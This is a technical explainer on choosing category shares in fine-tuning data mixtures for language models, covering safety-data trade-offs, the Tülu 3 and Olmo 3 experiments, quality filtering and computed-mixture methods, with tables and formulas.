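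Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that over-refusal would be the problem. They developed a midtraining stage that combines safety and general problems, and on Qwen3 4B they varied the share of harmful prompts while keeping the total amount of data fixed. When every prompt was harmful, the model gave no harmful answers, but over-refusal rose sharply and general ability fell. A share of 25% gave the best balance. The fall in general ability conflicts with the steady general scores in the table, possibly because midtraining used far more data, or because the "safety only" examples in SFT included some harmless prompts.

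The amount of safety data an SFT mixture needs also depends on the model's earlier training. Qwen3 4B gave harmful answers to 7.6% of harmful prompts after the midtraining and SFT on general data alone. Without the midtraining, it did so for 10.8%, even when half of the SFT data was about safety.

### The cost to reasoning models

Training a model to reason can make it less safe, so developers sometimes add a round of safety training afterward. *Safety Tax* (2025) gave a name to the result. The added round made reasoning models safe again but lowered their accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax formally. If $J(\theta)$ is a model's average score on harmless reasoning problems, $\theta_0$ is the model before safety training and $\theta$ is the model after it, then

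$$\text{safety tax} = \max\big(J(\theta_0) - J(\theta),\ 0\big)$$

Safety training can greatly lower a reasoning model's average score. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), ordinary SFT on the DirectRefusal safety dataset lowered s1.1-7B's average score from 57.8% to 18.5%, a drop of 39.3 points. The drop was 36.7 points with R1-ACT and 17.1 points with STAR-1. *Beyond SFT* (2025) also finds that the damage varies with the safety dataset, and recommends reinforcement learning instead of SFT.

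Such large differences between datasets suggest that much of the tax comes from the form of the answers. In the same 2026 experiments on s1.1-7B, rewriting the safety answers to resemble the model's own output reduced the tax from 39.3 points to 9.1 on DirectRefusal, and from 36.7 to 15.5 on R1-ACT. The models were about as safe as before, and sometimes safer. *ThinkSafe* (2026) goes further by having the model write its own safety reasoning, and reports better safety with reasoning ability largely intact. In math-only training, who wrote the solutions made a similar difference.

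There are also reasons to think that some of the safety tax will remain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier attempts to remove the tax reduced it but left a slight loss. A safety dataset that does less damage may also improve safety less. *Safety Tax* suspected that data written by a similar model would do less damage, and tested a DeepSeek model on safety data generated by another DeepSeek model. The safety gain was smaller than for other models, so the paper concluded that the trade-off still held. The later rewriting results are better evidence on this point because they compare different answers on the same model. In those results, the tax fell without a loss of safety.

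Most of this evidence comes from a separate stage of safety training, which is more like the refusal-only and math-only experiments than a broad mixture. Tülu 3's safety data and the 1% of safety data in *DataRx* had almost no effect on math scores, though those models don't write long reasoning traces. A developer who needs a separate safety stage could include some reasoning problems in it. A similar approach helped the 2023 LLaMA models, which had a little math in their chat stage. The results in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* suggest that including reasoning problems would preserve more of the model's other abilities but make the safety training somewhat less effective.

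## How do practitioners rebalance a mixture by hand?

Practitioners mostly rebalance by trial and error. They find a skill where the model lags, add data for it, retrain, check whether anything else got worse, and repeat. The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 teams both worked this way. Their experiments show more clearly which datasets help than what share each should have. Some teams instead filter the data by quality, which changes the balance as a side effect. TuluTalk, a mixture designed to correct for this, did about as well as the better of its two source mixtures with about a quarter less data.

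### Specialist models as a ceiling

Lambert and colleagues on the Tülu 3 team first trained Llama 3.1 on their previous mixture, Tülu 2, and noted the skills on which the resulting model trailed the best models of the time. For those skills, they collected public datasets, generated new examples, and dropped some older datasets that seemed worse than newer ones.

They then trained specialist models for each skill and kept the data that gave the best score on that skill, ignoring all other tests. The specialist's score estimates the highest score the general model could reach on that skill. Suppose the general model scores 65% on a math test. If the math specialist scores 78% with the same math data, a different mixture could bring the general model closer to 78%. If the specialist scores only 66%, changing the shares can't help much, and the team needs better math data.

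A specialist model's score is only an approximate ceiling for its category, because data from other categories can help too. In the OpenThoughts experiments, for example, training on science and code together gave a higher GPQA score than training on science alone. For safety, a specialist's score is useless as a ceiling, since a model that refuses everything does very well on most safety tests.

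Next, the team merged the specialists' data into a first general mixture and revised it repeatedly, adding or removing datasets to help lagging skills and shrinking very large ones. The team probably chose the reduced sizes by judgment, because seven of the datasets ended up at round numbers between 5,000 and 100,000 prompts, which would be unlikely if each amount had been optimized separately.

The team also removed training prompts that overlapped with its tests. It counted a test question as overlapping if more than half of its tokens fell within eight-token sequences that also appeared in a single training example. This catches math problems that differ only in their numbers. The team considered a dataset contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any test. If that test was reserved for the end of development, the team deleted the whole dataset. For other tests,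 it deleted the whole dataset if the model did about as well without it, and otherwise deleted only the matching examples. NuminaMath-TIR lost 11.3% of its examples this way, and WildChat lost 5.4%.

The team reports results for five intermediate versions between Tülu 2 and the final mixture. The first three added datasets to improve performance. The last two removed data that overlapped with the tests, and scores fell slightly. Some of the earlier gains probably came from training on the test questions. A team that accepted only changes that raised its scores would therefore have kept the contaminated data.

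The 8B model's average score rose from 48.3 with Tülu 2 to 60.1 with Tülu 3. The gains were largest on skills that the team had targeted: 30 points on IFEval, 22 on safety, 19 on HumanEval and 17 on MATH. MMLU barely changed, and TruthfulQA fell by 2.6 points. The team changed the datasets and many of the answers along with the shares, so these gains don't measure the effect of balance alone. *Fixing It in Post* says that developers of open mixtures often leave out the experiments that determined their ratios, which makes it hard for others to learn from them.

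### Testing one category at a time

Retraining on a full mixture to test every candidate dataset would take a lot of compute, so Ettinger and colleagues used a fixed base mixture of 100,000 examples. They trained one model on the base alone and others on the base plus up to 100,000 examples from a single category. For Olmo 3 Instruct, they ran these tests on OLMo 2, the previous model family, with a base derived from its SFT mixture.

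| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mixture | 30.1 | 6.6 | 23.2 | 61.7 | 5.8 | 29.5 | 50.0 | 25.2 | 29.0 |
| + Aya (multilingual) | 31.4 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 60.3 | 4.9 | 28.2 | 51.9 | 28.1 | 29.1 |
| + Code | 28.2 | 6.9 | 26.8 | 57.3 | 5.8 | 28.8 | 51.1 | 25.0 | 28.7 |
| + FLAN | 34.7 | 6.6 | 21.3 | 60.3 | 5.8 | 35.0 | 51.9 | 26.8 | 30.3 |
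| + Instruction following | 42.2 | 7.9 | 14.6 | 74.1 | 5.5 | 24.7 | 51.4 | 25.5 | 30.7 |
| + Math | 39.7 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 54.0 | 5.4 | 23.9 | 49.9 | 29.2 | 29.3 |
| + Safety | 28.2 | 6.5 | 14.0 | 56.0 | 6.8 | 28.3 | 51.7 | 24.8 | 27.0 |
| + Science | 34.9 | 8.3 | 20.7 | 57.3 | 6.8 | 25.3 | 53.4 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| + WildChat | 32.2 | 6.9 | 23.2 | 59.7 | 19.2 | 30.7 | 51.9 | 23.7 | 30.9 |

Most categories help with their own skill but can hurt others. Math data doubles the MATH score, and WildChat triples the AlpacaEval 2 score. Every addition except the instruction-following data lowers the IFEval score, by between 1.4 and 7.7 points. With the instruction-following data, the model solves 24 of the 164 HumanEval problems, compared with 38 for the base. The same data helps on GSM8K more than the math data does, perhaps because it teaches the model to give its final answer in the expected form.

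Adding 100,000 examples doubles the amount of data and halves the share of everything in the base, which makes it hard to tell what causes the side effects. If IFEval scores fall after code is added, the code may be interfering with instruction following, or it may only be diluting the existing instruction-following examples. A useful control would be to add another 100,000 examples from the base mixture instead.

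The average is also a poor guide to which data to include. WildChat has the highest average, but 13.4 of the 15.4 points WildChat adds across the eight tests come from AlpacaEval 2. Safety data has the lowest average, partly because none of the eight tests measures safety. The team still put about 110,000 safety examples in the final mixture.

For the Think models, the base was 100,000 examples from an extended version of OpenThoughts3, which covers math, code and science. Every addition to this base raised IFEval instead of lowering it, from 35.7% to between 39.6% (with Aya) and 70.4% (with persona instruction-following data). Even safety data added five points. This is probably because the base contained almost no ordinary requests, so adding almost any other data helped. How much a dataset helps therefore depends on what the mixture already contains.

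The team also replaced the code in this base with other code, which tests the quality of the code data more than its share of the mixture. With Nvidia's code data, HumanEval fell from 35.4% to 22.6%. With the team's own Python set, it fell to 30.5%, but the score on MBPP, another Python test, rose from 34.7% to 37.8%. Both replacement sets are in the final mixture.

Ettinger and colleagues say they included at least part of each dataset because they generally found each one helpful on at least one test. This standard is very lenient, because a useless dataset that moved nine independent scores up or down at random would raise at least one of them 99.8% of the time.

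To set the amounts, the team tested whole candidate mixtures over several rounds and relied partly on reading the data. For example, it sorted the WildChat prompts by topic and removed or reduced excessive greetings and requests for images. The team judged that this improved the model's answers. The team also chose its final checkpoints partly by asking them a set of questions and reading the replies.

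For preference tuning, the team controlled the comparison better by fixing the total at 100,000 prompts and replacing half of a nearly uniform mixture with prompts from one category. Adding code prompts this way lowered coding scores, perhaps because the better and worse answers to those prompts differed too little in quality. The team then wrote nine candidate mixtures by hand, chose the best, and reported that the handmade mixtures beat nearly uniform sampling. Choosing the best of nine exaggerates the gain, however, because even if all nine were equally good, the highest score would be expected to exceed their average by about one and a half standard deviations by chance.

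The team made some decisions before running any experiments. For example, it capped WildChat at 35% of the preference prompts early on, and a footnote suggests this was a reaction to reading WildChat prompts for a month.

### How quality filtering changes the balance

*Fixing It in Post*, the TuluTalk paper, started from quality ratings instead of test scores. A judge model had already rated every prompt in Tülu 3 and SmolTalk. For single-turn answers, the paper used a reward model to score the quality of each answer, then subtracted the score of a reference model's answer to the same prompt. The judge rated multi-turn conversations as a whole, from 0 to 5.

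The team first kept only examples with excellent prompts. Multi-turn conversations also needed a rating of 5, and single-turn answers had to score above the median for excellent prompts. These filters left about 80,000 examples in total from samples of about 100,000 per mixture.

Such a filter changes the balance whenever some categories pass more often than others. If category $i$ has share $w_i$ and a fraction $q_i$ of its examples passes, its new share is

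$$w_i' = \frac{w_i q_i}{\sum_j w_j q_j}$$

In SmolTalk, the judge rated 88% of the math prompts excellent, but only 43% of the information-seeking prompts and 39% of the editing prompts. Keeping only the excellent prompts would raise math's share from 23% to about 33%, and lower information seeking from 21% to 15% and editing from 11% to 7%. The rule about answers probably has a similar effect, because it uses one median for all categories, and math and code answers tend to score higher. In the 80,000 examples the team kept, information seeking fell to 12%.

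A simple way to prevent this is to rank the examples within each category and keep the same top fraction of every category. Every $q_i$ is then equal, and the shares don't change. The team instead repaired the mixture afterward by listing the categories whose share had fallen by more than a threshold. For those categories only, it accepted examples with slightly lower ratings, such as excellent prompts with a conversation rating of 4, or good prompts with answers in the top quarter. This added 3,000 examples.

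| Training data | Llama average | Llama IFEval | Llama GSM8K | Llama HumanEval | SmolLM2 average | SmolLM2 IFEval | SmolLM2 GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 100,000 | 48.07 | 66.0 | 65.9 | 50.6 | 33.73 | 49.1 | 40.3 |
| SmolTalk, 100,000 | 48.88 | 65.7 | 67.7 | 52.4 | 34.32 | 47.9 | 42.9 |
| Filtered, 80,000 | 48.33 | 64.4 | 66.6 | 48.8 | 33.93 | 49.2 | 44.7 |
| Repaired, 83,000 | 48.55 | 63.9 | 69.5 | 51.2 | 34.19 | 52.5 | 43.0 |

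Filtering appears to hurt Llama's coding, but the model solved only three fewer HumanEval problems than it did with the Tülu 3 sample. A shortage of code probably didn't cause the drop, because coding prompts were among those most often rated excellent.

The repair was meant to restore instruction following, but IFEval rose by 3.3 points on SmolLM2 (the paper's text gives 2.6) and fell by half a point on Llama. GSM8K rose by 2.8 points on Llama and fell by 1.7 on SmolLM2. The 3,000 examples moved both scores in opposite directions on the two models, and chance is the simplest explanation. Both filtered sets also averaged lower than the SmolTalk sample, though they had fewer examples.

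The paper's table lists the same SmolLM2 figures for GSM8K and for HellaSwag, a commonsense test. The reported averages are consistent with the individual scores only if HellaSwag is about 53%, so the GSM8K figures are probably right and the averages are still usable.

### How much TuluTalk gains

The team then applied the repaired recipe to the full datasets to produce TuluTalk, which has 808,000 examples. The team also trained models on a simple merge of Tülu 3 and SmolTalk.

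| Training data | Examples | Llama 3.1 8B average | SmolLM2 1.7B average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 939,000 | 50.32 | 35.16 |
| SmolTalk | 1.04 million | 51.38 | 35.49 |
| Both, merged | 1.98 million | 50.74 | 35.73 |
| TuluTalk | 808,000 | 51.62 | 35.89 |

Whether these gaps mean anything depends on how much scores vary between runs. If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their random seed, and each mixture has $k$ runs, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

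$$s\sqrt{2/k}$$

The five Tülu 3 runs with different seeds have a standard deviation $s$ of about 0.13, so the difference between two mixtures with one run each has a standard error of about 0.18. TuluTalk's lead of 0.24 over SmolTalk could therefore easily be chance, but its leads of 1.30 over Tülu 3 and 0.88 over the merged data probably are not. These estimates are rough because the seed runs used a different set of tests. After preference tuning, TuluTalk's lead over SmolTalk was 0.12.

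The most informative comparison is with the merged data, which contains everything in TuluTalk plus the 1.17 million examples (59% of the merged data) that the recipe rejected. Including those examples did not raise the average score of either model.

There is little sign that better balance produced the gain. On eight of the 14 tests, the Llama model trained on TuluTalk scored between the models trained on the two source mixtures. It beat both on IFEval and GSM8K, but by only 0.3 and 0.1 points over the better of the two. Its largest leads were 1.4 and 2.0 points, on two commonsense tests. (By the corrected scores in an appendix, it also led slightly on GPQA, with 29.3% compared with 28.8% for SmolTalk and 27.8% for Tülu 3.)

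The recipe changes balance and quality at once, so the design can't separate their effects. A random sample of 808,000 merged examples would provide a baseline. Compared with that baseline, a random sample with TuluTalk's category shares would show the effect of balance alone, and a filtered set with the merged data's shares would show the effect of quality alone. The team didn't train models on any of these sets. It also lacked the computing budget to test other rating cutoffs.

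### When to leave the mixture alone

Sometimes it is better not to rebalance. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) pretrained two versions of a 2-billion-parameter model that differed in the order of the pretraining data and in how training ended. To test whether the difference between the versions would survive SFT, they fine-tuned both on the same Tülu 3 data, since separate mixtures could have caused any gap.

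A fixed mixture might still suit one version better. Luo and colleagues reduced that risk by also training on a dataset based on GSM8K and on a mixture of math and code. The same version did better with all three kinds of data.

### A worked example

Suppose a team has a mixture of 100,000 examples with 40 million answer tokens. All numbers here are invented. The table shows the audit and the mixture the team eventually chooses.

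| Category | Tokens per answer | Examples before | Token share before | Examples after | Token share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 600 | 40,000 | 60% | 32,000 | 48% |
| Code | 400 | 20,000 | 20% | 20,000 | 20% |
| Chat | 250 | 24,000 | 15% | 24,000 | 15% |
| Science | 500 | 2,000 | 2.5% | 8,000 | 10% |
| Precise instruction following | 150 | 4,000 | 1.5% | 16,000 | 6% |
| Safety | 40 | 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 1% |

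The team can't tell from the audit alone whether 60% is too much for math. To choose a target, it trains a specialist model for each skill except safety. The general model is within two points of the specialists in math, code and chat. It trails by 8 points in science and by 15 on a test of unfamiliar constraints, so the team decides to add data for those two skills.

The team generates 6,000 new science problems and 12,000 new instruction-following examples, because repeating the existing ones can lower scores. It writes new types of constraint, keeps the types used in its tests out of the training data, and removes any new prompts that overlap with test questions.

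The new examples add 4.8 million tokens. To keep the token budget fixed, the team removes 8,000 math examples, which also total 4.8 million tokens. It picks them at random, because removing the worst ones would change the quality of the math data as well as its share.

It then trains on the rebalanced mixture and retests. It also trains on a version with the math cut but no new data, to measure the effect of the cut alone. Each score below is an average over three runs.

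| Test | Original | Specialist | Math cut only | Rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 75.0 | 76.0 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| Code | 60.0 | 62.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Chat | 20.0 | 21.0 | 20.2 | 20.1 |
| Science | 30.0 | 38.0 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Unfamiliar constraints | 25.0 | 40.0 | 25.2 | 32.6 |
| Harmless requests refused (lower is better) | 8.0 | – | 8.1 | 8.3 |

If a single score has a standard deviation of one point between runs, the standard error of a difference is $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.8. The team therefore ignores differences smaller than about 1.6 points. Only science and unfamiliar constraints clearly change, and both improve. Cutting math without adding anything leaves both skills unchanged, so the gains come from the new data and not from math's smaller share.

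The rebalanced model still trails the specialists by about 4 points in science and 7 on constraints, so the team adds more data and tests again. If another 6,000 science problems raise the science score by only half a point, the team stops adding them and looks for better problems.

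## Can the best shares be computed?

The best shares can be computed only roughly. Several methods calculate a mixture's shares from small training runs, and the calculated shares often give a lower loss than shares chosen by people. Gains on tests are less reliable. The most thoroughly tested method raised the average score on Tülu 3 for all three models, but for two of them the whole gain came from one coding test. For the third, using an equal number of examples per category did slightly better than using the calculated shares.

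### A loss curve for each category

The team in the worked example used its judgment to cut math from 60% to 48% of the tokens. Li and colleagues replace that judgment with a formula that predicts the loss in each category for any division of the token budget. Software can then search for the division with the lowest total loss.

More data lowers the loss, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Data from other categories can also help, so the formula counts it as a smaller amount of the category's own data. If a category has $N$ tokens of its own and the rest of the mixture has $M$, its predicted loss is

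$$L = C\,(N + kM^{\alpha})^{-\beta} + E$$

$E$ is the loss that no amount of data would remove, $C$ sets the size of the part that data can reduce, and $\beta$ sets how fast that part shrinks. The term $kM^{\alpha}$ represents transfer. If a million tokens of code help with math as much as 50,000 tokens of math would, the term equals 50,000.

Li and colleagues estimate the constants with the design described earlier, changing the amount of one category at a time. This takes one shared starting run plus four variations per category, or 13 short runs for three categories and 25 for six. Each category has five measurements and five constants to fit, so a close fit is weak evidence that the formula is right. $M$ is also the same in all five runs, so the data determine only the product $kM^{\alpha}$. The runs therefore can't show how transfer grows with $M$, which the calculation relies on when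 it extrapolates to larger budgets.

The formula also assumes that $k$ is positive, so other categories can only help. It can't represent the harm that math data did to instruction following in several of the experiments above.

For a budget of $B$ tokens, the best shares $w_i$ are those that minimize

$$\sum_i \left[C_i\big(w_iB + k_i(B - w_iB)^{\alpha_i}\big)^{-\beta_i} + E_i\right], \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

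Li and colleagues prove that this sum is convex, or bowl-shaped, when every $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, so standard software can find the lowest point without getting stuck elsewhere. Trying another budget takes no further training.

### Why every category keeps a share

Ignoring transfer, one more token in a category lowers its loss by about

$$\beta C N^{-\beta-1}$$

Since $\beta$ is small, the value of a category's next token is almost inversely proportional to $N$. If the category's data shrinks to a tenth, its next token becomes about 11 times as valuable. At the best division, the next token is equally valuable in every category. A category that the model learns slowly may therefore get a small share, but cutting it to almost nothing would make its next token more valuable than those of the other categories.

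The paper's "No Domains Left Behind" theorem proves less than its name suggests. A category can still get no data if its first token would help no more than an extra token in another category, as could happen with strong transfer between categories. The theorem also concerns predicted loss, so it doesn't guarantee good test scores in every category.

### The constants for one model

Li and colleagues publish the constants for Llama 3.2 3B. The last column below shows how much the loss falls, as calculated from those constants, when a category grows from 660,000 to 1.32 million tokens.

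| Category | $C$ | $k$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $E$ | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 1.1562 | 0.1948 | 0.5288 | 0.0510 | 1.0967 | 0.020 |
| Code | 0.9820 | 0.1235 | 0.5235 | 0.0439 | 1.2679 | 0.016 |
| Math | 0.7512 | 0.0401 | 0.4467 | 0.0430 | 1.4934 | 0.012 |

For general instructions, $660{,}000^{-0.051}$ is about 0.505, so the part of the loss that data can reduce is 1.1562 × 0.505 = 0.584. Doubling the data multiplies this by $2^{-0.051}$, or 0.965, which lowers the loss by 0.020. General instructions help most and math helps least. With a budget of 20 million tokens, the calculation gives about two fifths to general instructions, a third to code and a quarter to math.

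The transfer terms look tiny. If $N$ and $M$ count tokens, as the paper's definitions say, 1.32 million tokens from the other two categories have the same effect as only about 340 tokens of general instructions, 200 of code or 22 of math. That would mean the categories hardly affect one another.

But the fit probably measured $N$ in units of 660,000 tokens, not in single tokens. The paper plots all three curves as overall perplexity, and all three include the same starting model, trained on 660,000 tokens of each category, so they should agree at that point. They give 1.68, 1.81 and 1.92 there if $N$ is in tokens, but all give 2.24 if $N$ is in units of 660,000 tokens. With the larger unit, the effect of data from the other categories is not negligible. It is equivalent to having 28% more of a category's own data for general instructions, 18% more for code and 5% more for math.

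Another problem is that each curve probably shows how the average over all categories changes as one category grows, rather than how that category's own loss changes. The math curve never falls below 1.49, yet the same model reached a perplexity of 1.41 on math in a later test. If so, the table shows which data is most useful overall, and the $k$ column doesn't measure transfer into a particular category. The recommended shares are less sensitive to these problems. Changing the unit moves each share by less than two points.

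A developer who cares more about some categories can give their losses more weight in the sum. Li and colleagues tried the extreme case of counting only the loss on medical questions. The resulting mixture was 67.7% general instructions and 32.3% medical data. A model trained on it answered 76.8% of the medical questions correctly, compared with 76.4% for a model trained on the same amount of medical data alone. The general data did not lower accuracy, but the gain is too small to show that it helped.

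### Against a grid of mixtures

To check the calculated shares, Li and colleagues trained models on all 21 ways of dividing the budget into eighths with at least one eighth for each category. They did this for four models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and for budgets of 5, 20 and 200 million tokens. Perplexity averaged 0.66% higher with the calculated shares than with the best of the 21 divisions.

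The individual results range from 0.1% better than the grid to 2.1% worse. The paper finds no significant growth in the gap as budgets increase, but the gap in its figures averages about 0.3% at 5 million tokens, 0.6% at 20 million and 1.1% at 200 million. This trend matters because real mixtures can have billions of tokens.

A 1% gap is also significant. For the 8B model at 200 million tokens, the gap was 0.022, about a fifth of what the model gained from ten times as much data. The tables list only the best of the 21 mixtures, so they don't show how much worse an arbitrary choice would have been. If most of the mixtures were within 1% of the best, calculating the shares had little benefit over choosing a mixture arbitrarily.

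### Reweighting Tülu 3

As a harder test, Li and colleagues used the method to try to improve a real mixture, Tülu 3, while keeping the total number of tokens fixed. For Llama 3.1 70B, this produced the shares given earlier, with far less math and far more safety data. They compared the results with the original shares and the two equal divisions.

The table gives the average of six test scores, then the average of the five that remain without HumanEval.

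| Model | Tests | Original | Equal tokens | Equal examples | Calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | All six | 50.1 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 50.4 |
| | Without HumanEval | 50.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | All six | 61.1 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 63.8 |
| | Without HumanEval | 64.4 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | All six | 64.4 | 67.6 | 68.5 | 68.0 |
| | Without HumanEval | 66.1 | 68.8 | 69.7 | 69.5 |

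The gain on Qwen is convincing because all six scores improved. The gains on the Llama models depend entirely on HumanEval. On the other five tests, the original shares were the best of the four for both Llama models. With the original shares, the 70B model scored 44.5% on HumanEval, less than the 8B model's 47.0%. A model that size can surely write better code, so many of its answers were probably in a form that the grading program couldn't run. The calculated shares raised the 70B model's score to 68.3%, and equal tokens raised it to 71.3%.

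The most important baseline is equal tokens per category, since it requires no calculation. The calculated shares beat it on all three models, but only by 1.3, 0.2 and 0.4 points. Those gaps are smaller than the 2.6-point spread among Tülu 3's 70B runs.

Equal shares can do badly, though, when the data is divided more finely. *DynamixSFT* (Shin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gave equal shares to Tülu 3's 19 datasets instead of its six categories. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 56.7 on ten tests, compared with 61.6 with shares proportional to dataset size, and its IFEval score fell from 72.8% to 60.5%. With equal shares, the model trains as much on the 24 handwritten prompts as on a dataset of 100,000. In a run as long as the original, each of those 24 prompts would appear about 2,000 times per pass.

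### Repeating scarce data

The calculated shares also lowered the Llama models' IFEval scores, from 65.3% to 51.2% at 70B and from 54.5% to 48.2% at 8B. Li and colleagues suggest that repetition caused the drop. To fill the larger share of precise instruction following, the 70B mixture used the same examples nearly eight times as often, and the model may have overfitted to them.

The other results only partly support this explanation. On Qwen, IFEval rose from 57.7% to 61.3%. At 70B, perplexity on unseen examples from the same category improved from 2.17 to 2.06, while IFEval fell by 14 points. A model that had only memorized its training examples should have become worse at predicting new ones. Perhaps the 70B model learned the dataset's style too well, or the cut to some other category lowered its IFEval score. A run with the same shares but newly written examples would help settle the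 question.

Repetition can even help. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps the number of training updates fixed while making more passes over fewer examples. Both Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B did better on AIME and GPQA this way, much as in the math-only experiments described earlier. The examples contain long reasoning traces, and a model may need several passes to learn from thousands of tokens of reasoning, while it has much less left to learn from a short answer with one constraint after the first pass.

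A simple safeguard is to limit how often the data can repeat. If category $i$ has $S_i$ tokens available, one can add the constraint

$$w_iB \le rS_i$$

where $r$ is the largest allowed number of passes. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FastMix*, recommend a limit of about three times a source's original size, based on their experience with industrial data. Under that limit, precise instruction following would have stopped at about 6% of Tülu 3 unless the developers wrote more examples.

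### Shares from the prompts alone

Some methods need no trial runs. Renduchintala, Bhatia and Ramakrishnan (2024), in *SMART*, calculate shares from embeddings of the prompts. Their method picks tasks one at a time, each time choosing the one that adds most to the coverage of the whole collection. A second set of grade-school word problems adds little once the first is in, so it gets fewer examples. If adding task $j$ brings a gain of $g_j$, its share is

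$$w_j = \frac{1 + g_j + \tfrac{1}{2}g_j^2}{\sum_k \left(1 + g_k + \tfrac{1}{2}g_k^2\right)}$$

Three tasks with gains of 2, 1 and 0.5 would get 55%, 27% and 18% of the examples.

The team tested this on FLAN's 1,840 tasks with three 7B models. In one set of results with 100,000 training examples, SMART averaged 45.0 over MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 42.1 for equal shares and 41.2 for shares proportional to task size. But SMART also chooses which examples to use within each task, so some of the gain may come from better examples. In *Chameleon*, Xie, Tonin and Cevher (2025) also derive shares from embeddings, and report lower perplexity in every fine-tuning category than with equal shares.

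SMART is better suited to removing redundancy among hundreds of similar tasks than to dividing a budget between math and safety. Prompt embeddings measure how similar two tasks are, but not how much training each needs. The method would also produce the same shares whether the model being trained is already strong at math or weak at it.

### Adjusting to the training loss

Other methods read the training loss as the model learns. Zhang (2026), in *DomainPilot*, fits a curve to the loss in each category,

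$$L(D) = aD^{-\alpha} + b$$

where $D$ is the number of training steps. A category gets a larger share if its loss is falling slowly, is still far above its predicted floor $b$, or has a high floor. For Qwen3 1.7B, the method raised the share of terminal-agent data by 25%, software engineering by 15% and science by 12%. It cut chat by 8% and left math unchanged.

Scores rose from 23.2% to 27.0% on LiveCodeBench and from 54.5% to 58.1% on a tool-use test. Scores on AIME and MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of MMLU) each rose by about two points. The skills that got more data improved most, but the published curves don't show why these were the right amounts. In four of the five categories listed, $a$ is smaller than one ten-billionth, so the curve is a flat line at $b$, and $\alpha$, which the method uses as the speed of learning, has no effect on it. Zhang also didn't compare the result with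 equal shares. The planned second stage, which would measure how categories affect one another, has not been done yet.

DynamixSFT changes the shares during the run itself. Every 50 steps, it tries one training step on a small batch from each dataset and records how far the loss on that batch falls. If $Q_k$ is the smoothed record for dataset $k$ and $p_k^{(0)}$ is its original share, the new share is proportional to

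$$p_k^{(0)} e^{\beta Q_k}$$

Here $\beta$ is a setting that controls how strongly the record counts. The method also guarantees every dataset a small minimum share.

On Tülu 3, Shin and colleagues report an average of 63.1 for Llama 3.1 8B with their shares, compared with 61.6 with the original shares. The baseline's ten scores are identical to those that Lambert and colleagues published, so Shin and colleagues probably didn't retrain that model. Differences in how the two groups trained or tested their models could account for some of the gain. The result for the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, 33.1 compared with 31.4, doesn't have this problem.

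The method also depends heavily on the shares it is meant to improve. On the 1B model with Tülu 2, it averaged 27.7, against 26.7 for the original shares. Without the factor $p_k^{(0)}$, it averaged only 25.9. A large fall in loss on one batch shows that the model can learn that batch quickly, but the batch may still not be useful.

### Small models as stand-ins

A developer can also search for good shares on a small model, called a proxy, and use them to train a large one. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) did this for pretraining, using a model with 280 million parameters to set the shares for one with 8 billion. The larger model matched the baseline's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps.

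Proxies are harder to use for SFT because they must already be capable pretrained models, and they may not have learned the same things as the large model. Song, Tian and colleagues (2026) chose the SFT shares for the Chinese model Ruyi2 by fitting smooth curves to results from models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In *Ruyi2 Technical Report*, they call this more scientific than guesswork, but they don't compare the chosen shares with any others.

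FastMix does make such a comparison, and it needs only one proxy. It alternates between training the proxy and adjusting the weight $w_i$ of each dataset, using

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla L_i$$

where $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on held-out data, $L_i$ is the loss on dataset $i$ and $\eta$ is the step size. This is the same dot product that measures transfer between tasks. A dataset gains weight if training on it also lowers the held-out loss.

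Tan and colleagues used FastMix with a general 1.5B Qwen model to choose data shares for a 7B Qwen math model, with scores on two math tests as the target. The 7B model averaged 65.4 on tests of math, coding and science, compared with 59.9 for the next best method. The search took 2.2 GPU-hours, compared with 117 for the other method. However, the other method had to train 64 proxy models, and the average score includes the small AIME test. FastMix also optimizes only one step ahead, so it can give too little weight to data that helps later in training.

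Drawing on their industrial work, Tan and colleagues advise caution with proxies below half a billion parameters, where the calculated shares become noisy. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, are more optimistic about small proxies. They trained small and large models on the same pretraining mixtures and compared how the mixtures ranked. The correlation with the rankings from billion-parameter models was above 0.89 for models with just 15 million parameters, and 0.73 for models with 1 million. This result may not carry over to SFT, because small and large models both start pretraining from nothing, while a tiny proxy would start SFT with far fewer abilities than the model it stands in for.

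### Averaging models instead of mixing data

Model merging avoids most of the training. Starting from the same model, one trains a separate copy on each dataset, then averages the copies' parameters:

$$\theta(w) = \sum_i w_i\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of the copy trained on dataset $i$. The averaged model is meant to perform about as well as one trained on a mixture with shares $w_i$. If it does, testing new shares only requires averaging the parameters again and evaluating the result.

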